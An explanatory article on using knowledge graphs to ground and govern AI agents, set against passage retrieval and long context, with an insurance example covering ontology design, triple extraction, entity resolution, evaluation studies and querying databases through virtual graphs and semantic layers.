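# Knowledge graphs as a source of facts and a means of control for AI agents, compared with passage retrieval and long context

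## What a knowledge graph gives an AI agent

A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between named things. For example, "Ana Ruiz holds policy P-17" links a person to an insurance policy through the relation "holds", which runs from the person to the policy. Search engines, online shops and banks have kept graphs like this for years. As AI systems that answer questions and carry out tasks have spread, companies have started to place knowledge graphs between those systems and company data, hoping for better answers at lower cost and a trail that an auditor can follow.

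### What a model reads

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by writing the continuation in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, charges by the token. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes.

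A model's context is everything it reads for one answer, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the question and any documents supplied with the question. The models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have a context limit of one million tokens, or about 2,500 pages, based on Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

On its own, a large language model (LLM) only produces text. To build an agent, engineers connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a database or a mail program. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

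An agent needs outside facts because its model's knowledge stops at a certain date. For Claude Fable 5.1, that date is June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. A company's private files are a harder case because they were never in the training text. If asked about them, a model may write a fluent but wrong answer.

Raw access to the data does not always help either. In *The knowledge layer for enterprise AI*, Jesús Barrasa gives the example of a database column that reads "status = 2". The application's code and the analyst who has worked with it for years both treat that as "suspended pending review", but nobody has written it down where an agent could read it. Barrasa works for Neo4j, which sells a graph database, so he has an interest in recommending graphs, but undocumented codes like this are common.

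### Supplying text

Passage retrieval is the usual way to give a model outside facts. The technique dates from 2020, and most people know it as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software splits the documents into passages, and a second model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software embeds it in the same way and ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. It then inserts the top few passages into the context, and the language model writes its answer from them.

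Short passages isolate a fact but may cut off the sentence that explains it, while long ones keep the explanation but include irrelevant text. Many systems also rank passages by the words they share with the query, using formulas such as BM25, because embeddings can miss an exact name or number.

In agentic search, the agent searches, reads the results, rewrites the query and searches again. Anthropic describes a version in which the agent keeps only pointers, such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and loads the content when it needs it. File and folder names help it choose what to load. For example, a file called test_utils.py in a folder called tests is probably there for testing. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads one file of instructions at the start and finds everything else with search commands as it goes. Repeated searching takes time, and an agent without good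 guidance can fill its context with results from fruitless searches.

With long context, the developer gives the model whole documents, or a whole collection if it fits, without first selecting what is relevant. Anthropic warns of "context rot", in which a model recalls any particular item less reliably as the number of tokens grows. This happens partly because the model relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens produce *n*² pairs, which is a million pairs for a thousand tokens and a trillion for a million. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual, and steeper in some models than in others. Its engineers wrote this around the launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5, several model generations ago, so the decline may well be gentler now.

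### Supplying facts as a graph

A knowledge graph holds separate facts where the other methods hold text. Each fact is a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Take an invented insurer whose records contain four of them:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana Ruiz | HOLDS | policy P-17 |
| Agent 2 | SOLD | policy P-17 |
| policy P-17 | COVERS | house H-4 |
| claim C-9 | FILED UNDER | policy P-17 |

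Agent 2 is one of the insurer's salespeople, not an AI agent. The four triples form a graph because they share P-17, which is the object of three and the subject of one. The *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) from W3C, the web's standards body, attributes much of the method's power to this reuse, since software can move from one triple to the next through what they share.

Scholars still disagree about what counts as a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines it inclusively as a graph of data "intended to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real ...", with entities as its nodes and relations as its edges. Under that definition, a graph may also hold general statements. If it holds the fact that Santiago is the capital of Chile and the rule that all capitals are cities, software can add that Santiago is a city, although no one entered that fact.

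General statements of this sort belong to the ontology, the written definition of which kinds of things and relations a graph may contain and what they mean. The insurer's ontology would list customers, salespeople, policies, houses and claims, and would specify that SOLD runs from a salesperson to a policy. It might add that anyone who holds a policy is a customer, so software can conclude that Ana Ruiz is a customer. An ontology also guides which facts are added to a graph. Microsoft's *Foundry IQ Knowledge Graph*, a product announcement of November 2026, describes a system in which the user defines the ontology and a language model then extracts the facts that match it from the documents.

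Companies often keep this data in ordinary database tables and use the graph as a second view of it. The case for a graph is strongest when nobody knows in advance what the data will look like. Hogan and colleagues imagine a tourist board in Chile that designs a table of events with one column each for name, venue, type, start and end. The board then finds events with two names, events with several venues and events without a date, and each discovery forces a laborious redesign. In a graph, the board adds another edge or leaves one out. The drawback is that a missing edge can be ambiguous. If the insurer's graph has no SOLD edge for a policy, an agent cannot tell whether the customer bought it without a salesperson or whether someone forgot to record the sale.

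There are two kinds of graph store. The first follows the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a W3C standard in which everything is a triple and each thing can have a global identifier that looks like a web address, so that two organisations can refer to the same thing without confusion. Users query RDF graphs in a language called SPARQL. The best-known public graphs, including Wikidata and DBpedia, mostly follow RDF, according to *CypherBench* (2024), a paper on querying graphs with language models. Industry has tended to use the second kind, the property graph, in which nodes and edges have types and properties of their own.

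Neo4j is the most popular property-graph database, and its query language is Cypher. In April 2024 the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) published GQL, a standard query language for property graphs. The two languages share most of their core syntax, as Neo4j and Amazon told their customers in a joint letter, *GQL*. One of the few differences is that GQL adds a node with INSERT, while Cypher uses CREATE.

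Property graphs and RDF differ most in how they record facts about facts. If the insurer wants to record that Agent 2 sold P-17 on 3 May, a property graph stores the date on the SOLD edge. A plain RDF triple can't hold the date, so the modeller adds a node that represents the sale and attaches the date to it. In W3C's example, recording that Bob has been interested in the Mona Lisa since October 1998 takes four triples. The same difference arises when recording where a fact came from or who approved it.

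The idea of a knowledge graph is much older than AI agents. Richard Richens of the Cambridge Language Research Unit built a "semantic net" for machine translation in 1956, and the phrase "knowledge graph" was in print by 1972. Its present popularity dates from 2012, when Google announced in *Introducing the Knowledge Graph* that its search engine now used a graph of more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts.

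### One question, four ways

Someone at the insurer asks which agent sold the policy behind claim C-9. This is a multi-hop question because the answer takes two linked facts. Suppose the claim form for C-9 gives P-17 as the policy number, the policy document names Ana Ruiz and the house, and a monthly sales list puts P-17 next to Agent 2.

| Method | What the model reads before it answers |
| --- | --- |
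| Passage retrieval | The claim form, which mentions C-9, and several passages about agents, sales and claims in general; the sales list only if it happens to rank high enough |
| Agentic search | The claim form, and then, after a second search for P-17, the policy document and the sales list |
| Long context | Every claim form, policy and sales list that fits |
| Knowledge graph | The result of a query: Agent 2 |

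Passage retrieval struggles here because the question doesn't include P-17 and the sales list doesn't include C-9. If the insurer had printed the salesperson's name on the claim form, a single search would have been enough and a graph would have added nothing. Agentic search solves this by reading the policy number on the form and then searching for it. A long context contains both facts needed for the answer, but the model has to find them among thousands of similar lines.

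With the graph, the agent writes a query. In Cypher it might look like this:

```
MATCH (a)-[:SOLD]->(p)<-[:FILED_UNDER]-(c {id: 'C-9'})
RETURN a
```

This query finds whoever sold the policy under which the insurer filed claim C-9. The database follows the two edges and returns one name, so the model has almost nothing to read. But a person or program had to put the facts into the graph beforehand and get them right. If a clerk attached C-9 to policy P-71 by mistake, the query returns the wrong salesperson with no sign of an error. The agent also has to use the graph's own relation names. A query for SOLD_BY, which is not one of them, would find nothing.

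Turning prose into triples also discards "nuance, qualification, and context-dependent meaning", as *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) argues. For example, the policy document behind the triple "P-17 COVERS H-4" may exclude flood damage. Unless the ontology has a place for exclusions, an agent that reads only the triple will miss this one.

### Grounding and governance

An answer is grounded when the model draws it from supplied facts that a reader can point to. All four methods can ground an answer, but none is enough on its own to establish whether the agent should have used those facts. That requires governance, which means controlling which facts and actions an agent may use and keeping a record that others can check.

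Sulpovar and colleagues illustrate the gap with a purchasing agent that approves a vendor based on a risk threshold in the company's policy documents. Six months later an auditor objects, because the company had revised that threshold a year before the approval. The search index contains both the archived policy and the current one and does not distinguish them. Retrieval worked in the sense that the text was relevant and the agent followed it. The system kept no record of which version the agent read, so nobody can establish this afterwards.

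One proposed remedy is a layer beneath retrieval that records each document's author, approval status and tamper-evident version history, and admits only approved, current documents to the search index. Sulpovar and colleagues tested a form of this on thirty questions, with outdated versions planted among the documents. Governed selection passed 97% of the time and BM25 keyword ranking 90% to 93%, a difference of one or two answers, but governed selection used about a third as many input tokens. In a second experiment, they repeated each of fifty queries unchanged over 1,060 synthetic documents, and a typical embedding index returned different sets of documents for 80% of the queries. An auditor who reruns an agent's search on such an index may get different documents from those the agent used.

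A knowledge graph can control which facts an agent uses, but only if someone builds the controls into it. If the insurer revises the terms of P-17, a graph may hold both versions, just as a folder does, and an agent can quote the old one with a correct pointer to its source. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) makes the same point about "flat" graphs, which store relations but nothing about their control. It proposes language models as reviewers for each subject area, which check every proposed triple against the evidence before admitting it and log the decision.

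Governance also covers definitions. Barrasa describes companies that write what they know into each agent separately, in prompts and custom tools. Each agent then has its own copy, so when the meaning of "active customer" changes, one team may update its agent this quarter and another may do so next quarter or never. Barrasa proposes one shared ontology that all agents consult, with language models suggesting definitions and people deciding which are official. The same layer would enforce access rules, so an agent handling claim C-9 could look up who sold the policy but could not open Ana Ruiz's other files.

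### The companies' three claims

Vendors lead with accuracy when selling knowledge graphs. Neo4j's *From data to intelligence* has the heading "3x better accuracy" and cites a study in which a model answered questions over a knowledge graph instead of over SQL, the standard query language for tables, alone. Microsoft compares its graph search with passage retrieval and reports that "Entity graph search answered 93.5% of queries correctly versus 26.1% for RAG". Its test questions concerned companies' filings to the US securities regulator and fell into six classes, including counting, tracing a source and finding what two companies have in common. Neo4j's claim is therefore relevant to buyers whose data is in tables, and Microsoft's to buyers whose data is in documents.

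Microsoft also claims that the graph saves tokens. In the same test, the graph needed 64.3% fewer tokens than passage retrieval, roughly 4,700 per question against 13,200. Microsoft's headline figure, "improving evidence recall by 43% while using 52% fewer tokens", compares a combination of graph and ordinary retrieval with ordinary retrieval alone. Evidence recall is the share of the needed evidence that a search finds. Microsoft still advises ordinary retrieval where a single passage contains the answer.

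The last claim is that people can trace an agent's answers, and more companies make it than either of the others. Neo4j promises that "every retrieved fact and inference can be traced back to its source", and to the policies that govern its use. Graphwise, which also sells graph software, offers "a traceable, reliable source of truth" on its home page, *Automate Knowledge. Trust your AI*. SiliconANGLE's *Knowledge graph architecture for enterprise AI* (2026) credits Shan Rizvi of Thumos Care with the view that graphs give businesses "traceable, auditable AI reasoning they own". Tracing sources shows which facts went into an answer, while tracing reasoning shows what the model did with them. In an interview reported in Gayton's *Neo4j makes knowledge graphs shared context for AI agents* (2026), Barrasa said a user should be able to see where the agent's data came from and which pieces of it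 went into the answer.

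## Designing a graph and filling it from documents

An agent could find out who sold policy P-17 because someone at the insurer had defined a relation called SOLD and recorded the sale under it. People choose which relations to define before any software reads a document, and a poor choice is hard to fix once thousands of triples depend on it.

### The questions a graph must answer

Designers begin by listing the questions that the graph must answer, which ontology engineers call competency questions. They use the list to set the scope of an ontology, to check its content and to find existing ontologies worth reusing, according to *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026). The insurer's claims department might start with four:

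- Who sold the policy behind this claim?
- Did the policy cover the house on the day of the damage?
- Was anyone living in the house that day?
- Has anyone repaired the damage?

The graph needs start and end dates for each policy to answer the question about cover. It needs tenants and the dates of their tenancies to answer the one about who lived there, and a designer who copied the insurer's database tables might leave these out. The ontology can omit details that no question requires, such as the color of the front door.

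An ontology may need terms that don't appear in the questions it has to answer. In *CQ4OE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked through the questions that accompany six published ontologies, one of them about African wildlife. The question "Which plants eat animals?" names two kinds of things, plants and animals, and the relation "eats". The experts also needed a third kind, the carnivorous plant, and the statements that a carnivorous plant is a plant and that it eats some animal. They kept a statement only if the question could not be answered without it. An insurer can apply the same test and drop anything that no question needs.

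The team discarded 145 of the 255 published questions. Some asked about individual things, which is harmless, but others needed outside knowledge or had no answer in the ontology they accompanied. Every question is worth testing against the finished design.

Language models can also draft the questions. *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (2025) compared questions written by people, generated from fixed patterns, and generated by language models, all from the same requirements. Reviewers agreed most about the human questions, which were also the simplest and easiest to read.

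### Things, relations and owners

The insurer's questions mention people, policies, houses and claims. Making customers and salespeople sub-kinds of person lets one node represent an employee who both sells policies and holds one. If the ontology treats the two as unrelated kinds, that employee gets two nodes.

Each role then needs its own relation, such as HOLDS or SOLD between a person and a policy. If the only relation were LINKED TO, an agent would learn that Ana Ruiz and Agent 2 are both connected to P-17 but would have to guess which of them bought it. Designers should also choose one direction for each relation, so that "sold" and "was sold by" do not become two relations for the same fact.

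| Relation | From | To | How many | Owner of the definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HOLDS | person | policy | at least one holder per policy | head of underwriting |
| SOLD | salesperson | policy | at most one salesperson per policy | sales director |
| COVERS | policy | house | at least one house per policy | head of underwriting |
| FILED UNDER | claim | policy | exactly one policy per claim | claims manager |
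| RENTED | person | house | no limit; start and end dates | claims manager |
| WITNESS TO | person | claim | no limit | claims manager |
| REPAIRED | person | house | no limit; date | claims manager |

The limits help catch mistakes. If two salespeople have SOLD edges to P-17, either one edge is wrong or the rule is, perhaps because colleagues sometimes share a sale. A minimum also makes some missing edges easier to interpret, since a claim without a policy is always an error.

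The last column matters most when people disagree. Records Authority's *5 Knowledge Graph Myths Blocking Production*, an article for records managers, recommends making one role, not a committee, accountable for each core concept. It also suggests deferring any kind or relation if nobody can name an application or decision that it serves. Before launch, the company should know who approves a change and what happens when a source system is retired.

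### Ontologies written by experts and by models

A language model can propose all of this in seconds, and several teams have compared such proposals with experts' work. They usually score the proposals with F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of the model's output that is right and recall (*R*) is the share of the expected output that the model produced. A high F1 requires both to be high.

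Li and colleagues asked nine models to write ontologies for 118 questions. Average F1 was 59.7% for kinds of things and 31.8% for relations. On average, about a fifth of the statements needed for a question were found, and only 2.1% of questions had all of them found. The average share of needed statements found rose from 18.3% to 24.2% when the models could use tools to find and repair faults.

The models' hierarchies were especially sparse. In an ontology about water systems, the experts had recorded that a water meter is a meter, a meter is a sensor and a sensor is a device. The models tended to skip the intermediate levels and link each kind directly to a very general one, so an agent that asked for all sensors would miss the water meters.

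These scores probably understate how much a model can help a builder. The scoring required strict matches with one expert design, although a domain can have several workable ones, and the models reworded the names of relations much more often than the names of kinds. All nine models came from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families, so the test did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Still, rewording can't account for relations that are missing from the ontology altogether, so the 2.1% figure is hard to dismiss.

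*AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) starts from documents instead of questions. Its software first extracts triples and lets the model label each entity freely. It then merges true synonyms, such as "movie" and "film", but keeps "documentary film" separate because a documentary is a kind of film. Next it arranges the labels in a hierarchy and works out which kinds of entity each relation connects.

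The team compared the results with small ontologies handmade by experts. On test sentences linked to Wikidata, 54% to 59% of the model's kinds matched the experts' exactly. On a second set, linked to DBpedia, 27% to 42% did. Most of the rest were broader or narrower than the expert's choice, and 6% to 12% were unrelated.

The rules about which kinds a relation may connect were much worse, with exact matches in 9% to 12% of cases on the Wikidata set and 19% to 36% on the other. The software sets each rule to the narrowest kind that covers every example it has seen, so one odd label can make a rule too broad. If the model once labels a salesperson as a company, the narrowest kind that covers both people and companies may be "thing", and SOLD would then accept a house as a seller.

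A company's own definitions are harder to recover because many of them are not in the database. In *AgentOnto* (forthcoming, 2027), Pan, Zuo and colleagues counted 46 business concepts that a public set of retail analysis tasks required but the database's structure did not contain. Their software also looks for definitions in business documents and worked examples. It records each entry's sources and whether a separate model check has confirmed the entry. It then generates practice tasks to find gaps, and accepts a correction only if it fixes the fault and leaves a list of other answers unchanged. A human owner could work the same way by keeping the competency questions with their expected answers and rerunning them after every change.

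### From passages to triples

With an ontology in place, software can split the documents into passages, use a language model to extract the things and relations in each passage, and combine the results into one graph. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) found this sequence in most of the systems they compared in *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework*. Some systems also store a short description with each thing and relation, which preserves a little of what a bare triple leaves out.

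Splitting a document into passages can separate a fact from its subject. The test sentences that Chepurova and colleagues used come from the middle of Wikipedia articles. One describes a series of paintings about the migration of African Americans, and its reference triple gives the ethnic group of Jacob Lawrence, whom the sentence never names. A model judged that 48.8% of the reference triples in this set had no support in their own sentence. A model that produces such a triple has used outside knowledge, which an insurer would not want in a graph of its own files. A simple precaution is to send every passage with its document's title, date and author. In *SocraticKG* (2026), the model first rewrites the text as questions and answers, then extracts triples from each pair and discards any that contain an ambiguous pronoun.

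The prompt lists the permitted kinds and relations with their definitions and specifies the form of the output. For one sentence of a letter, the insurer might want a record like this:

```
subject:   Tom Vale (person)
relation:  RENTED
object:    H-4 (house)
until:     2026-02-20
negated:   no
source:    letter 118, "my tenant, Tom Vale, had moved out on 20 February"
```

The last line lets a person compare the triple with its source text. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) also describes a trade-off in how much help to give the model. With instructions alone, the model is more likely to invent facts or vary its format. Worked examples make it more precise, but it then produces too many relations like those in the examples and overlooks others.

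Sometimes extraction fails only because of the output format. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) tested six local models with the same minimal prompt and 500 text samples. F1 ranged from 0.04 to 0.67. Gemma-4 scored lowest, and the software could not parse its output for 98% of the samples. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) avoided this problem by restricting the model's output so that the relation field could contain only one of 28 listed names. However, if no listed relation fits the sentence, the model may choose the nearest one.

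### One claim letter

Suppose this letter reaches the insurer:

> 9 March 2026. I am writing about claim C-9 on my policy, P-17. On 2 March a pipe burst in the kitchen. The house was empty, as my tenant, Tom Vale, had moved out on 20 February. My aunt, also Ana Ruiz, found the water the next morning. The plumber, Leo Park, has looked at the pipe but has not repaired it. Yours, Ana Ruiz

The letter doesn't identify the house, but the software can fill in H-4 because the graph already records that P-17 covers only that house. A careless extraction might produce the middle column of this table.

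| Words in the letter | Extracted triple | Correct triple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "claim C-9 on my policy, P-17" | C-9 FILED UNDER P-17 | the same |
| "Tom Vale, had moved out on 20 February" | Tom Vale RENTED H-4 | Tom Vale RENTED H-4, until 20 February 2026 |
| "My aunt, also Ana Ruiz, found the water" | Ana Ruiz, the policyholder, WITNESS TO C-9 | Ana Ruiz, the aunt, WITNESS TO C-9 |
| "has not repaired it" | Leo Park REPAIRED H-4 | Leo Park NOT REPAIRED H-4, as of 9 March 2026 |

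The wrong triples look as tidy as the right one. An agent that reads them will conclude that the plumber has finished, that a tenant may have been living in the house when the pipe burst, and that the only witness is the claimant. If the policy limits cover for empty houses, the claim could depend on the missing date.

The ontology caused the negation error, because it had a REPAIRED relation but no way to record a repair that did not happen. The 28 relations in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* include negative ones, so that a contradiction between two texts stays visible in the graph. The insurer could add a NOT REPAIRED relation or a "negated" field. Either is better than omitting the triple, since a missing edge could also mean that no document mentions a repair. An exception can also express negation. *Beyond Tables* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues,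 2026) gives the example of a document in which all managers except Bob work on a project. Software must not link Bob to that project. Hopes and failed attempts need labels as well. In *EmpiriGraph-Psy*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted findings from psychology abstracts and marked each relation as validated, hypothesized or null, where null means that the study tested the relation and found no support.

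The prompt in *Time is Not a Label* (2026) has the model attach two dates to every triple, the date in the text and the date on which someone observed the fact. The model must work out relative expressions, so "the next morning" becomes 3 March, and leave the field empty if the text mentions no time. If the text gives only a month, the model must enter the first day of that month, which is risky for an insurer. Had Ana Ruiz written "in February", the graph would show Tom Vale leaving on 1 February, though she had not given a day. Storing "February 2026" would be more accurate.

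A statement that a fact has ended can add a triple that seems to contradict the original. *ATOM* (2025) avoids this by converting a statement such as "John Doe is no longer the CEO" into an end date on the original fact. Tom Vale's departure likewise becomes an end date on RENTED.

### Deciding who is who

Telling the two Ana Ruizes apart is a task for entity resolution, the step of working out which mentions refer to the same thing. *Less is More* (2025) describes the usual process. Software first sorts the mentions into blocks, often by kind, to avoid comparing every pair. Within each block, it looks for matching mentions and groups them into single nodes. Blocking by kind keeps Paris the city apart from a person named Paris, but it can't separate the two Ana Ruizes, because both are people.

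Matching entities by name alone can merge different people. To count duplicates in graphs about human smuggling, *LINK-KG* (2025) first used a program to score how well one name fits inside another, then linked names that scored at least 75% and treated every connected chain as one entity. Because "Ruiz" fits perfectly inside both "Ana Ruiz" and "Pablo Ruiz", this method would treat all three names as one person. It is a reasonable way to find pairs for a human to inspect, but a poor rule for merging customer records.

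*Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) uses a looser rule that merges two nodes of the same kind if their information differs without conflicting. That may suit a paper about a few metal samples, but it fails easily with people. If the insurer has the aunt's phone number and the niece's address, nothing conflicts, and the rule merges the two women into one node.

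Extraction can also create several nodes for one entity. In *CORE-KG* (2025), 30.38% of the nodes in a baseline graph were duplicates, often because a name appeared once in full and elsewhere as initials. An agent that finds only one of the nodes may miss some of that person's claims. Wrongly merging two entities is usually worse, because it creates facts that no document contains, such as that a claimant witnessed her own damage. A wrong merge is also harder to undo unless every triple still points to its original passage.

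For this reason, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) had people judge merges and splits separately. Joining "MBTA" to "Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority" was a correct merge, and keeping apart two entities that are both called Brother Jack was a correct split. The insurer has better evidence than names, such as customer numbers and dates of birth. It could merge two nodes automatically when those agree, and otherwise keep them separate, linked by a POSSIBLY SAME AS edge, until someone has checked them.

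### How well extraction works in tests

The best-documented comparison with human work is by Zhao and colleagues. Three psychology students made reference graphs for 210 abstracts, and the team tested several models against them. The best setup split the work into five requests, two to GPT-5.4 and three to GPT-5.2, and reached an average F1 of 0.74 per abstract. The human annotators agreed with each other slightly more than that, so part of the remaining gap comes from texts that people also read differently. The score may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because the team aligned the graphs by structure rather than by name. Of 100 aligned node pairs the team inspected, 87 referred to the same thing.

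Chepurova and colleagues found large differences between subject areas. Qwen3-Next, one of their two models, recovered 83% of the reference triples in politics and 43% in culture, counting only triples that the source sentence supported. Between 70% and 91% of the triples it extracted were not in the reference. Many of these may be true facts that the narrow reference omits, so the test measures recall but not precision.

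The same team also ran a test called MINE, in which software searches the finished graph for 1,500 facts from 100 essays. With GPT-4.1 as the extractor, their method kept 85.9% of the facts, or 88.0% when it started from Wikidata's hierarchy of kinds. KGGen, an earlier method, kept 82.4%. Even the best of these graphs failed to return about one fact in eight, and the test does not count false triples.

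Smaller models do worse with little guidance. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) tested eight models, giving them only the task, the output format and a list of kinds and relations. The best, Mistral-Small 3.2, reached a strict F1 of 0.49. Companies that must keep documents on their own machines may have to use models of this size.

Relations are a weak point in extraction, as they were in ontology design. *KGCQual* (2026), which scores triples against the grammar of their source sentences, found that every system it examined handled relations worse than the entities they connect. In the insurer's letter, too, the software found Leo Park and the house but got the relation wrong.

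Even strong models differ in what they extract from the same documents. In *FinGREAT* (2026), GPT-6 extracted 13,571 passages from 300 company filings as evidence for relations, while Gemini 3.1 extracted 4,061. An open model, Nemotron 3 Super, extracted 8,742, of which 4,130 matched GPT-6's. Two insurers with the same files and the same ontology could therefore build very different graphs by using different models.

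### What to sample and check by hand

Builders rarely have a reference graph to compare against, but they can check a random sample of triples against their source passages. *MedKGent* (2025) graded triples as incorrect, likely incorrect, likely correct or correct, and counted the last two grades as valid. Two annotators with training in medicine and computer science graded triples, and the team compared a model's grades with theirs. If the grades agree well, the model can grade many more triples than people could.

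The sample need not be huge. If 180 of 200 randomly chosen triples are right, the estimated accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about two percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 86% and 94%. But a random sample may contain very few negations or shared names, so it makes sense to also check extra triples from sentences with "not", "except" or "no longer", and every merge of two people with the same name.

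Sampling triples cannot reveal facts that the software missed. To find those, someone must read a few whole documents, list the facts needed to answer the competency questions, and look for each one in the graph.

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose checks that need no human reader, including how many triples cite evidence, how much of the source text the triples cover, how often triples break the ontology's rules, and whether repeated extraction gives the same result. They tested their framework only in a small trial, so nobody yet knows how well these measures predict wrong answers. A triple such as "Leo Park REPAIRED H-4" would pass most of them because it cites a real sentence, breaks no rule and may well reappear on a second run.

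A correct answer is weak evidence that the graph search found the necessary facts. In one trial, a capable model sometimes answered correctly from its training even though the search had missed those facts. Questions about private files make a better test because the model cannot have learned the answers in training.

### Sequeda's myths

Juan Sequeda has spent some two decades on these problems and was head of the AI lab at data.world, a data-catalog company, in 2025. In a talk that year, *The Hidden Cost of Ignoring Semantics* (2025), Sequeda argued that companies already do much of the work of modeling and mapping their data, but do it ad hoc and overlook its value. In November 2026 Sequeda presented a list of lessons and myths at KMWorld (2026), a knowledge-management conference. Records Authority groups them under five mistaken beliefs:

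- A knowledge graph makes a language model accurate.
- A graph built from structured data also covers a company's text.
- The ontology is the product.
- A project has to start big.
- Governance can wait until after launch.

A graph contains somebody's decision about what "customer" means and which source prevails when two disagree. If that decision is out of date, the company has, in Records Authority's words, "a faster way to retrieve the wrong answer". Vendors' headlines encourage the belief that a graph makes answers accurate, but even a large measured gain, like the threefold improvement that Neo4j advertises, can leave a model wrong often.

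Sequeda's list also includes "You can't automate understanding", which is stronger than the evidence if taken literally. Pan and colleagues' software recovers business definitions from documents and examples, and Li and colleagues' poor results come from models that were not the strongest available. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a model can find a definition someone has written down, but the company has to choose between conflicting ones. For example, sales may count anyone with a quote as a customer while underwriting counts only policyholders. Records Authority therefore wants a named owner for each definition and people whose job includes maintaining the model.

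A graph built from database tables leaves out the information in the text of policies, emails and contracts, so a company should document what its graph omits. If the insurer's graph holds only the claims table, an auditor who assumes it also includes claim letters will see no witness listed and conclude that the claim had none.

The advice on size is to begin with one bounded use and add others as they prove useful. But Sequeda calls identity "the root of integration pain", and Records Authority concludes that even a small pilot needs stable identifiers for its core entities. If the claims department gives its customers new ID numbers for a trial, the sales department can't connect its own records to them later until someone works out again which Ana Ruiz is which.

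## Querying company databases through a graph

Facts in letters and contracts have to be extracted, but an insurer already keeps many of its facts in database tables, such as who holds each policy, what they have paid and which claims are open. It could copy those tables into a graph database and keep the two synchronized. Alternatively, it could leave the data where it is and use software that translates each graph query into SQL. The agent then queries relations such as HOLDS and SOLD, and the existing database supplies the answer.

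### A graph without a copy

The translation relies on the ontology and a second file, the mapping, which links each kind of thing and each relation to particular tables, columns and conditions. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) published both files for an insurance database in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, and other teams have since reused the database under the name ACME.

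The ACME database has no column for the person who sold a policy. Instead it has a table of roles, in which each row links a policy to a person and gives a code for that person's role. For policy P-17, the table might contain these two rows:

| Policy | Person | Role code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P-17 | 41 | PH |
| P-17 | 2 | AG |

Person 41 is Ana Ruiz and person 2 is Agent 2. The table definitions include the code column but not the meanings of PH and AG. The mapping supplies these meanings by creating the graph's agents only from rows with the code AG and its policyholders only from rows with PH.

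Suppose someone wants the policy number of every policy that agent 2 sold. The SPARQL query, written in the ontology's own terms, is short. Words that begin with a question mark are unknowns that the database fills in.

```
SELECT ?number WHERE {
  ?policy :soldByAgent  ?agent .
  ?policy :policyNumber ?number .
  ?agent  :agentId      2 .
}
```

The software looks up each term in the mapping and assembles SQL along these lines:

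```
SELECT policy.policy_number
FROM policy
JOIN agreement_party_role AS r
  ON r.agreement_identifier = policy.policy_identifier
WHERE r.party_role_code = 'AG'
  AND r.party_identifier = 2
```

The database runs the SQL, and the software returns the result as if it had come from a graph. This arrangement is called a virtual graph. The insurer could instead run the mapping once and store the resulting triples, but that copy would go out of date as the tables changed. With a virtual graph, the mapping needs upkeep, because renaming a column breaks every rule that refers to it.

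A mapping can also contain small calculations and corrections. The ACME mapping divides annual premiums by twelve to give a monthly figure. It also specifies which column holds the claim number. The claims table has both a Claim_Identifier, which is an internal key, and a Company_Claim_Number, which is what staff call the claim number. When GPT-4 wrote SQL for a question about claim numbers, it returned the internal key.

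Software can generate a mapping directly from the structure of a database, but it can't generate the business meaning this way. Pan and colleagues tried one such tool, Ontop, on two public data sets. On the air-quality data, its mappings reached the right data in 88.1% of connection tests, but an agent using them answered only 14.5% of requests correctly because the mappings contained no definitions of what the requests were about.

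### Three ways to reach the SQL

The simplest design has no graph. Developers give the model the table definitions and the question, and it writes the SQL. This works for any question that can be answered from the data, but the model has to guess at whatever the definitions leave out, such as the code for a salesperson.

In the second design, the model reads the ontology and writes a graph query, which software translates using the mapping. The model no longer needs to know the tables, but it can still follow the wrong relations when writing the query.

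In the third design, people define the company's measures, entities and permitted joins in advance, the model picks from them, and code rather than the model builds the SQL. Companies usually call these definitions a semantic layer. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as an intermediate mapping between business concepts and physical tables, which can also hold synonyms and access rules. The entities and permitted joins form a graph, whether or not the vendor calls it one.

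dbt Labs sells a widely known semantic layer. Two of its employees, Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, explain that the model only has to break a question down into the right measures and the right ways of grouping them, and that a program called MetricFlow then writes the query by fixed rules.

| Design | What the model reads | What the model writes | Typical failure |
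| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQL from table definitions | Names of tables and columns | The whole SQL query | A query that runs with the wrong column, value or join |
| Graph query | The ontology | A graph query, which software translates | A wrong path through the graph |
| Governed choice | Defined measures, things and routes | A selection from them | A wrong selection, or no answer because a definition is missing |

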